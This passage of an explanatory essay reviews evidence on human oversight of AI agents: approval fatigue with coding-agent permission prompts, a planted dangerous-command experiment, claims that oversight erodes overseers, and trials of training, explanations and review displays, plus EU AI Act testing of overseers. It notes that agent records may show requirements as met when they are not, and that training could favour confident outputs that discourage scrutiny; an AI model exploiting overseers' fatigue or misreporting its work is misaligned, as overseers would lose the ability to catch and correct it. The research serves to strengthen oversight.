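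Self-reports have since become much more optimistic. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the studies involved different people and value isn't the same as speed.

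More recent measurements confirm that the tools are improving. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used one of two models to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the pilot compares only these two models, so it can't show whether the median worker's figure of "three times as fast" is correct.

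This evidence bears only indirectly on competence, because a developer could know exactly where an agent errs and still misjudge how long she spends waiting for it and correcting it. But the first trial shows that people can work with a tool for many hours, in a field they know well, without noticing whether it helps.

### Better models or habit

Usage records show what programmers do, which may differ from what they say or believe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

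Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely, because a user who approves every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, while one who has switched off the requests can only interrupt. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

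Better models could justify looser supervision. On the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff set, Claude Code's success rate doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the longest turns grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that something else was also changing, perhaps users' trust or ambition.

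The evidence that programmers approve agents' actions out of habit comes mainly from permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

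That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a programmer approves 970, she may have refused all five dangerous ones and 25 harmless ones, or she may have refused 30 at random, in which case she probably approved all five dangerous ones. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they may be saving their attention for the plan, like the developers who treated it as a guide to everything that followed.

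An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An improvement in the model can't explain a decline within a single session, so habit or fatigue is the likelier cause. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

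The testers knew they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because the article announces an automated check that will replace most permission requests. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Habit therefore probably explains part of the rise in automatic approval, and better models may well justify another part. Anthropic's usage data can't separate the two, because they don't record how often people interrupted an agent that was going wrong or how often they let it continue.

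### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to know the work, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. She keeps these abilities by using them, but the agent now does the work that used to exercise them. The more reliable the agent is, the less often she has to step in and the harder it is to stay alert. When a rare and serious failure occurs, she is less able to deal with it than she was before she had the agent.

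The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, while depriving them of the practice that would prepare them. The NTSB addressed the same problem when it advised Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that older machines didn't pose. Developers train language models partly on people's approval of their output. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simple plans that discourage scrutiny, which would make the next model harder to oversee. They don't show that this has happened.

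The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that attention fades over minutes or hours. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports this fairly well, and the drop in detection after a correct task supports it weakly. The second is that skill fades over months or years, and there is little evidence of this in programmers. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment reported "getting rusty" at coding. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from overseeing an agent.

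They also cite the developers' shortcuts reported in the interview study that Passi co-wrote. The interviews cover only one point in time, so they can't show that the developers used to be more careful or more skilled. To show a decline, researchers would have to test the same programmers before and after a long period of working with agents.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, better programmers fixed more silent defects, which supports the premise that oversight depends on skill in the work itself. Participants with more experience of agents didn't fix fewer defects, which suggests that using agents doesn't quickly erode that skill, but with only 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also improved in the second round, so overseeing an agent doesn't always make people worse at it, at least over an hour or so and when somebody shows them their mistakes.

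Anthropic's large study of sessions likewise found that users who knew the subject succeeded more often. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. However, a language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Passing tests also counted as verification, so a session could count as a verified success even if it left a defect that the tests missed.

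### Adaptation, better tools and better agents

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it is still working. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second point is stronger, since an update can change where an agent makes errors. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved between rounds, which suggests that people can adapt within an hour, but they had received feedback on every task, which programmers rarely get at work.

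Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations are of little use to someone too tired to read them critically, and that organisations also need to provide breaks, training and suitable incentives. Redesigned displays may help more than this suggests. Some tools, like the automated check on dangerous commands, don't depend on the overseer's attention, but they take over only part of her job. The check won't detect, for example, that the agent has ignored refunds.

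The remaining objection is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has built such agents yet and that current rules require oversight. A legal requirement doesn't make oversight effective, so their reply depends on the first point, which is sufficient for now. Even an agent with no bad intentions can make mistakes, such as merging two classes that are back to back.

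One remedy Mitchell and colleagues recommend is for overseers to regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to check an agent's work. Employers may find this hard to arrange. In METR's second trial, many developers didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, even though they could choose the tasks and earned $50 an hour. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

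## Experiments with training, explanations and displays

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which may preserve an overseer's own skills but teaches her nothing about the system. Researchers have also tried explaining how a system works, teaching people where it fails and redesigning the displays they use. Several of these remedies improved people's understanding or raised their confidence. Not as many helped people catch more errors, and in some experiments people caught fewer.

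The remedies give the overseer information about either a program's general competence or the case at hand. A lesson on the kinds of photograph that the program misreads is of the first kind, and the overseer has to remember it and recognise the photographs it applies to. A warning that the photograph in front of her is unusual doesn't rely on her memory, but somebody must have anticipated the problem and built a way to detect it.

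### Explaining how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools to write a job application letter in about 20 minutes. Whenever a participant pressed Tab, an assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had programmed it to add a spelling or grammar mistake to two randomly chosen suggestions out of every five.

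Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the program filters them, meant to give them a structural model.

| | Functional description | Structural description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the assistant, of 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
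| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rating for ease of use, of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The longer video improved understanding. For example, 79% of the people who watched it knew that the program filters suggestions before displaying them, compared with 21% of the others. But Grammarly, an automatic checker, found more mistakes in the letters of those who watched the longer video, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Rismani and colleagues had predicted fewer mistakes. A provider could cite the test scores as evidence that its explanation had worked, even though the letters had more mistakes.

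Anyone who ignored mistakes would have ended up with flawed suggestions about 40% of the time. Both groups did much better, so both were screening the suggestions, but the structural group did so less well.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that overtrust was a reason. A detailed explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it more than it deserved. They call this a "useful lens" rather than a definite explanation, and their survey gives it only weak support. The structural group found the assistant easier to use, but the difference wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for testing several ratings. Both groups mostly disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, with average ratings of 1.7 and 2.1 out of 5, so they knew the assistant made mistakes. The researchers also suggest that the structural group may have paid more attention to what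 the suggestions said than to how they were spelled.

The video could not have taught anyone where to look, because the mistakes appeared in randomly chosen suggestions and were unrelated to how the assistant normally works. The experiment therefore shows how an explanation affected people's vigilance, but not whether knowing a system's structure helps them find errors that result from it.

Its results are also fragile. In a pilot study with eight people, the difference went the other way. Of the suggestions that the functional group accepted, 22% contained a mistake, compared with 11% for the structural group. In the main study, 67% of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference in accepted mistakes was no longer statistically significant, though they found no sign that native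 language explained the difference. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, clarity and tone hardly differed between the groups. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that explaining a system makes people more careful, but only weak evidence that it makes them less careful.

### Teaching people where a system fails

Lessons about a system's weak spots are closer to what an overseer needs. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tested a short course that people took before working with an AI system. In the main task, people looked at blurred photographs taken from cars and decided whether each contained a traffic light. A detection program gave an answer, marked where it detected a light and displayed a confidence score.

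The researchers first recorded how 25 people made these decisions with and without the program. They then built the course as follows:

1. An algorithm looks for groups of similar photographs in which people rely on the program too much or too little.
2. A language model describes each group in words, such as an uncongested highway at night. It revises the description after seeing photographs that fit the words but don't belong to the group, and others that belong but don't fit.
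3. The participant judges one photograph from the group and finds out whether she and the program were right.
4. She reads the description, sees how often people and the program succeed on such photographs, and learns whether to use or ignore the program's answer there.
5. At the end, she repeats the lessons in which she gave a wrong answer.

The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In some versions of both tasks, the screen showed a recommendation to use or ignore the AI's answer whenever a case belonged to a known group.

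| | Traffic lights, correct | Exam questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only significant gain from any of the remedies. People who took the lessons also decided faster, in about 6 seconds instead of 8. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think this was partly because each GPT-3.5 answer came with a one-sentence explanation that often expressed uncertainty, so people already had a clue that the answer might be wrong. The AI was also so much better than the participants that knowing its weaknesses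 may have mattered less.

It is less clear that the content of the lessons produced the gain. Other participants practised on photographs from groups found by a different algorithm, with feedback but no descriptions, and reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than having no lessons. But it was only 2.2 points below the full course's result, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so practice with feedback may account for part of the benefit.

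Everyone who worked with the program, trained or not, had also read a card with its average success rate and its rates for six kinds of photograph. The program was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four and 86% of those with none. These figures are of little use to someone who can't tell whether a blurred photograph contains a traffic light, though she could at least see whether it fit another category on the card, "daytime or overcast weather". *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that such figures also come from a fixed set of test cases, so they are a poor guide when the system is given unfamiliar data.

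### Knowing a rule and using it

The traffic-light experiment measured decisions but did not directly test what people had learned about the program. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), an earlier experiment from the same line of research, did both. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI without first seeing its answer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine examples and wrote down a rule after each, such as that the AI was good or bad at a particular topic.

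Half of the participants wrote the right rules. They scored 63 out of 100, with partial credit, on the 15 test questions that followed, compared with 54 for the other half. This difference may overstate the value of the rules, because people who read carefully enough to find them would probably have answered more questions correctly anyway.

Participants who had written the right rules scored only 53 on the questions they handed over to the AI, even though their rules were on the screen beside each passage. The AI was right on 7 of each participant's 15 questions, so handing over questions at random would have scored about 47, while applying the rules perfectly would have scored close to 100. These participants did somewhat better at choosing which questions to answer themselves.

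Some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator also knew a rule and did not apply it, but they had to recall it under pressure. Here the difficulty was in deciding when a rule applied, rather than in recalling it. Someone given a rule about "music" must still decide whether it covers a passage about a singer's film career, and people who studied descriptions of a language model's errors had similar difficulty. Teaching people a machine's weak spots may therefore have to include practice in recognising new cases, with feedback on their answers.

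In both experiments, people took the test soon after the lessons, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts. Beggiato's drivers gradually forgot limits they had read about but never encountered. An employer who pays for a course on an agent's rare failures would want to know what staff remember after three months without seeing one, which an immediate test doesn't measure.

Other training covers AI in general rather than one system. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) examined how teaching people about machine learning affects their reliance on it. General lessons may teach people that AI makes mistakes without helping them tell which answers are wrong. In a separate test of a short AI-literacy course, students followed ChatGPT's wrong suggestions about as often as before but rejected more of its right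 ones. For example, if an assistant gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a student who accepts 90% of each accepts 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones. If the course lowers her acceptance of right answers to 80%, she accepts only 72 of them and still accepts 9 wrong ones.

### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Designers can display a model's workings while people use it, instead of teaching people about it in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 people in all (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments in New York. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some also saw the model's formula. In most of the experiments, the model used either two or eight features of the apartment.

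The simpler formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which worked well for ordinary apartments. The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, although they are of little use in a one-bedroom apartment, so the predicted price was far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's prices. But on ordinary apartments they followed those prices no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's results, though following them more closely would have improved their own estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula were worse at noticing the model's mistake and corrected its price less than people who didn't see one. A second experiment with prices closer to the American average produced the same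 pattern.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People had also just worked out what the model would predict, which may have kept their own estimates close to that figure.

The other two experiments helped test these ideas. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and its transparency no longer affected how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, people no longer had to predict the model's output, but those who saw the formula still corrected it less. This suggests that distraction was at least part of the problem. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula did not significantly reduce their corrections.

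The formula was useful to the researchers, who chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see that the model put far too much value on extra bathrooms. Someone with time to search for weaknesses before a system goes into use can learn a lot from its inner workings, while someone judging one case after another may only find them distracting. That is a reason to give the formula to the tester and the warning to the overseer. But the experiments covered only one kind of simple model and people with no professional stake in the answer, so the result may not hold for an experienced valuer who uses the same formula every day.

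### Flags, recommendations and confidence scores

The warning about bathrooms worked without teaching people anything about the model's general competence. A flag can make up for a lot of missing knowledge. If the screen marked the ten unusual cases in the earlier example, overseer A, who knew only the agent's overall success rate, could find as many errors in ten checks as B. But if an update moves the agent's errors to unmarked cases, A will follow the flags to the wrong cases, and the screen will look just as helpful as before.

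Mozannar and colleagues' recommendations also flagged individual cases, but they didn't help reliably. For people who had already taken the lessons, the recommendations brought no further gain on traffic lights and added almost two seconds to each decision. On the exam questions, people who received recommendations without lessons took six seconds longer and scored about five points lower than people who had neither, though the drop in accuracy wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

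A recommendation may be harder to use than a warning because the overseer has to trust a second machine's assessment of the first, so she needs a mental model of both. The warning pointed out a fact that she could check at a glance and left the judgement to her. The experiments also differed in that researchers wrote the warning for two extreme apartments that they knew the model would get wrong, whereas an algorithm issued the recommendations for many fairly ordinary cases.

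A confidence score is another kind of information about the case at hand. Everybody who used the traffic-light program saw one, yet people without lessons did no better with the program than on their own. A score may not be enough because the right decision also depends on how likely the person is to be right. If the program is 70% likely to be right about a photograph, a person should follow it only if her own chance of being right is lower. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Participants did better when they saw estimates of both the AI's confidence and their own.

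The confidence score must also separate good answers from bad ones. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer agents' scores did this no better than older agents' scores in web research. Until that changes, an overseer of such work would learn little about an individual result from a displayed confidence score.

### Displays for reviewing an agent's work

An agent that books tickets or compares prices may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them could spoil the result, whereas a traffic-light program gives one answer at a time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that uses a web browser for a person. It normally displays its plan, a list of its actions with summaries,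 and screenshots of the pages it visited.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with this normal display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

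Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- A flowchart of the agent's main steps, with links to screenshots.
- A paragraph that justified the answer, with similar links.
- A checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
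|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Paragraph | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's approach seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a plausible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried them out. The programmers who took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its code ran the same risk. The comparison between displays is only suggestive, though, because each display came with its own three tasks, and some tasks may have been harder.

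### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and participants could click through to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the normal display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

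Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Working back from the published averages shows where the difference came from.

| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
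| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display than with the normal one. Their accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the normal display and none with the new one. They also found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but there were so few participants that even this could be chance.

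The change in confidence may matter more. With the normal display, participants were much less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, and an overseer could use that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, they were equally confident in both. This finding is also tentative, because it rests on 11 wrong acceptances with each display and the estimated range for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero.

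The green ticks are a likely cause. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own record of what it had done. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a tick beside it. One participant said the checklist seemed "100% confident". A separate program that checked each requirement against the original web page might do better, but it would also make errors, so the overseer would have to learn when to trust its ticks.

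The list of assumptions looks more promising, although the study did not test it separately. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants in the first study noticed. If the assumption is on the screen, a person can correct it without knowing anything about the agent's competence, because she knows where she lives. The third study probably understated the value of such a list, since its tasks came from a benchmark with fixed answers and had nothing to do with the participants' own lives. Several of them said they would find the assumptions more useful in everyday work.

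None of these displays shows what the agent failed to look for. When participants in the first study asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent usually missed some because it didn't scroll down to the appetiser section. Its list of actions was accurate, and every recipe it returned might have been real. To notice the gap, a participant had to suspect that the agent would stop reading too early, and the displays were not designed to teach that kind of general knowledge about its competence.

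## How an overseer's understanding could be tested

Training and better displays may help overseers understand an agent, but a company still has to test whether they do. The EU AI Act requires that overseers be enabled to "properly understand" a high-risk system's capacities and limitations. The phrase could mean that they can predict where the system fails, that they can do their oversight job whatever they believe about the system, or that the organisation as a whole has the necessary knowledge. Each reading would require different evidence. A sensible test would measure both how well overseers predict the system's failures and how well they do their oversight job, though this takes more test cases than most employers would guess.

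### Predicting where the system fails

Article 14 gives some support to the view that understanding means prediction, because it lists understanding separately from interpreting the output, overriding it and stopping the system. If catching errors were enough, the duty to understand limitations would add very little to the rest of the list.

Foreseeing failures is also more useful in practice than recognising them after they happen, because the overseer can keep the agent away from tasks it is likely to fail. If she has time to check only ten cases in a hundred, she needs to predict which ten the agent is most likely to get wrong.

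The natural way to test an overseer's understanding is to check a record of forecasts she made before seeing the results. A quiz on the instructions wouldn't be enough, since the trainee captain on Asiana Flight 214 could have recited Boeing's note about the autothrottle and still expected the autothrottle to hold his speed. Even good forecasts don't prove that she will act on them. In the experiment with Wikipedia questions, people who had written down the right rules about the AI's strengths still often gave it the wrong questions.

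### Doing the job

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does, or what follows from it.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to see the risk and what to do about it.
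- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, the overseer can be ignorant of much about the system as long as she knows enough to do her job. How much she needs to know varies from job to job, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold vague.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) derive a similar standard from the legal text. On the related duty to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, they reject the view that a provider is not responsible for whether overseers actually become aware of it. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to check whether the measures worked. The same argument seems to apply to overseers' understanding.

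Suppose one recruiter wrongly believes that a program for ranking job applicants marks down long CVs. She reads every rejected application carefully and catches 95 of 100 unfair rejections. Her colleague can describe the program's weaknesses accurately but catches only 50. A test with planted errors would show that applicants are better off with the first recruiter.

But her success depends on having time to read every application. If the number of applications triples, she will have to choose which ones to read, and she will choose those with long CVs because of her false theory. A test of performance shows only how well she does under the conditions of the test, so a test of prediction is useful for getting some idea of what would happen if those conditions changed.

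### Knowledge spread across an organisation

Perhaps no single person can know enough about a complicated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as work that several people often share. In its example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, radiologists correct individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift in the system's performance.

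Some patterns of failure are visible only across many overseers' cases. If an agent gets one case in 200 wrong in a particular way, an overseer who handles 200 cases a month will see about one such error a month and may take it for an accident. An organisation with 50 such overseers will see about 50 a month and can look for the pattern. To prove that it knows about such weaknesses, the organisation could produce its error records and show how quickly the people on duty learn of a newly discovered one.

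That last step is essential. Article 14 refers to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", and knowledge that only other people have doesn't help them. Boeing and one of Asiana's ground instructors knew how the 777's autothrottle behaved in hold mode, but the pilots who needed to know did not.

Sharing oversight between people can also weaken it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Even if both reviewers are diligent, the second may add less than expected. If each catches 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. But if each still catches 80% overall, a tenth of all errors are of a kind neither can see, and they are independent on the rest, together they catch only about 89%.

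Organisational knowledge is therefore best treated as a way of supporting the assigned overseer, and a poor substitute for testing her.

### Whether anyone could pass

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world and argues that such policies ask overseers to do something people can't do. The research he draws on suggests that people often fail to catch an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override it when it is right. Green argues that requiring oversight anyway does harm because it lends legitimacy to algorithms that governments shouldn't use at all, and that it shifts attention from the vendor and the agency's leaders to the overseer.

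Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to go ahead.

Sterz and colleagues think the evidence is more mixed, and point to studies in which people did identify automated systems' errors. The silent-defect experiment doesn't support either side very well, because the programmers clearly had some ability but few companies would want to rely on them. They also did better after feedback, so a low score on a first attempt doesn't show what people could learn to do.

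Green's proposal needs a test of oversight at least as much as Article 14 does, because without one an agency has no evidence to produce. Under the proposal, if no trained overseer can pass the test, the company should conclude that it can't use the system for that purpose, instead of looking for a better overseer.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether a company complies with these requirements. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has received adequate training on the system's limitations and that there is a stop button. The second is an empirical test in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while somebody records whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly.

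Checklists are cheap enough for a small firm to use, but they mostly record what the company has done for its overseers, which may differ from what the overseers learned. In the writing-assistant experiment, an auditor could have ticked "received training" for both groups, including the one whose letters contained more mistakes. The list also has no natural end, since somebody can always add another item about skills, working hours or screen design.

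Empirical tests measure the result directly, but they require people who know how to design and interpret studies. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. The tests also need an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring program that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the provider's own 80% rule for fairness, yet an overseer could reasonably judge the selection fair. An auditor couldn't count that judgment as an error, as he could if she had missed a forged diploma.

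Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would miss the most worrying case, in which the overseers meet every item on the checklist but still can't find the errors. It would be safer to give everyone a small test, and a larger one to those who do badly.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, mixes the two in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The list includes training with known failure cases, regular planted anomalies, and a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond. An organisation has to measure something to tick those boxes honestly. But the list sets no pass mark, so an organisation whose operators catch 40% of the anomalies could tick the same boxes as one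 whose operators catch 95%. The EDPS says it did not design the list as a formal compliance test.

Regular records would also help in court. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single bad decision will rarely prove automation bias, because anyone can make one mistake, whereas the bias is a pattern. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would probably cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that an overseer wasn't paying attention. A company's records from planting errors every month would be better evidence than a re-enactment or expert testimony.

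### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard could settle how much proof a provider needs. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October, according to the German standards body's entry for it (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In December 2025, the plan was still to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one document, according to interim guidance from the Spanish AI agency (AESIA, 2025).

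The table of contents, which DIN publishes separately, includes a clause on testing for automation bias and another on training material for overseers. Only one heading contains the word "competency", and it concerns people who manually review matches from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. No heading mentions a test of whether overseers understand a system's capacities and limitations.

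Headings don't show what a clause requires, and the clause on training material may well deal with limitations. But both clauses on automation bias fit on a single page, so they are unlikely to contain a detailed test procedure. Laux and Ruschemeier had predicted that standards bodies would be reluctant to require costly experiments on every high-risk system. They proposed that standards instead refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements would change with the evidence.

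The draft will probably be more useful to providers than to employers. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but the duty to assign competent overseers falls on deployers.

Publication could follow fairly quickly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the European standards bodies decided to let such drafts skip the final formal vote if the vote at the comment stage was positive. Comments on an international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, closed in February 2026, but its title, given in DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), describes it only as guidance.

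### Forecasts on unseen tasks

An employer can test an overseer's understanding without waiting for the standard. The employer could start by giving her tasks she hasn't seen before and asking how likely the agent is to succeed at each. The agent then does the tasks, and someone who knows the right answers marks its work.

A common way to score the forecasts is to count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, square the gap between forecast and result, and average over all tasks. If the overseer forecasts an 80% chance of success, she scores 0.04 on that task if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower scores are better. Her average means little without comparing it to that of someone who knows only the agent's average success rate and forecasts that figure every time.

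The earlier example of overseer B shows why this comparison matters. The agent succeeded at 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, while B expected 85% and 55%. The table gives the average scores to expect with the ordinary mix of cases and with equal numbers of each kind.

| Forecaster | 90 routine, 10 unusual | 50 routine, 50 unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the average rate every time | 0.078 | 0.174 |
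| Overseer B | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Knows both true rates | 0.067 | 0.144 |

With the ordinary mix, B barely beats the guess, because her pessimism about routine cases cancels most of what she gains on the unusual ones. She would need more than 15,000 forecasts before her expected lead was twice its standard error, a rough test for ruling out luck. With equal numbers of routine and unusual cases, she would need about 170. A tester should therefore include a much larger share of unusual cases than the overseer meets at work, and should tell her so, because otherwise she will reasonably expect the ordinary mix.

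Overseer A, who knew only the average rate, does no better than the guess on the ordinary mix. On the balanced mix, she does worse if she still answers 91.5% every time.

### Hits and false alarms

The other half of the test measures what the overseer does. The tester mixes planted errors with correct work, and the overseer reviews it all on her usual screen, in the amount of time she usually has. The errors should come from the agent's own past mistakes where possible, because invented ones may be easier to spot. They should not harm anyone outside the test, so an overseer who is a recruiter, for example, would review fictional applicants.

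An overseer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so counting the errors she catches isn't enough to test her understanding. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signal from noise. A *hit* is an error that she rejects, and a *false alarm* is correct work that she rejects. *Sensitivity* is how well she tells errors from correct work, regardless of how strict or lenient she tends to be.

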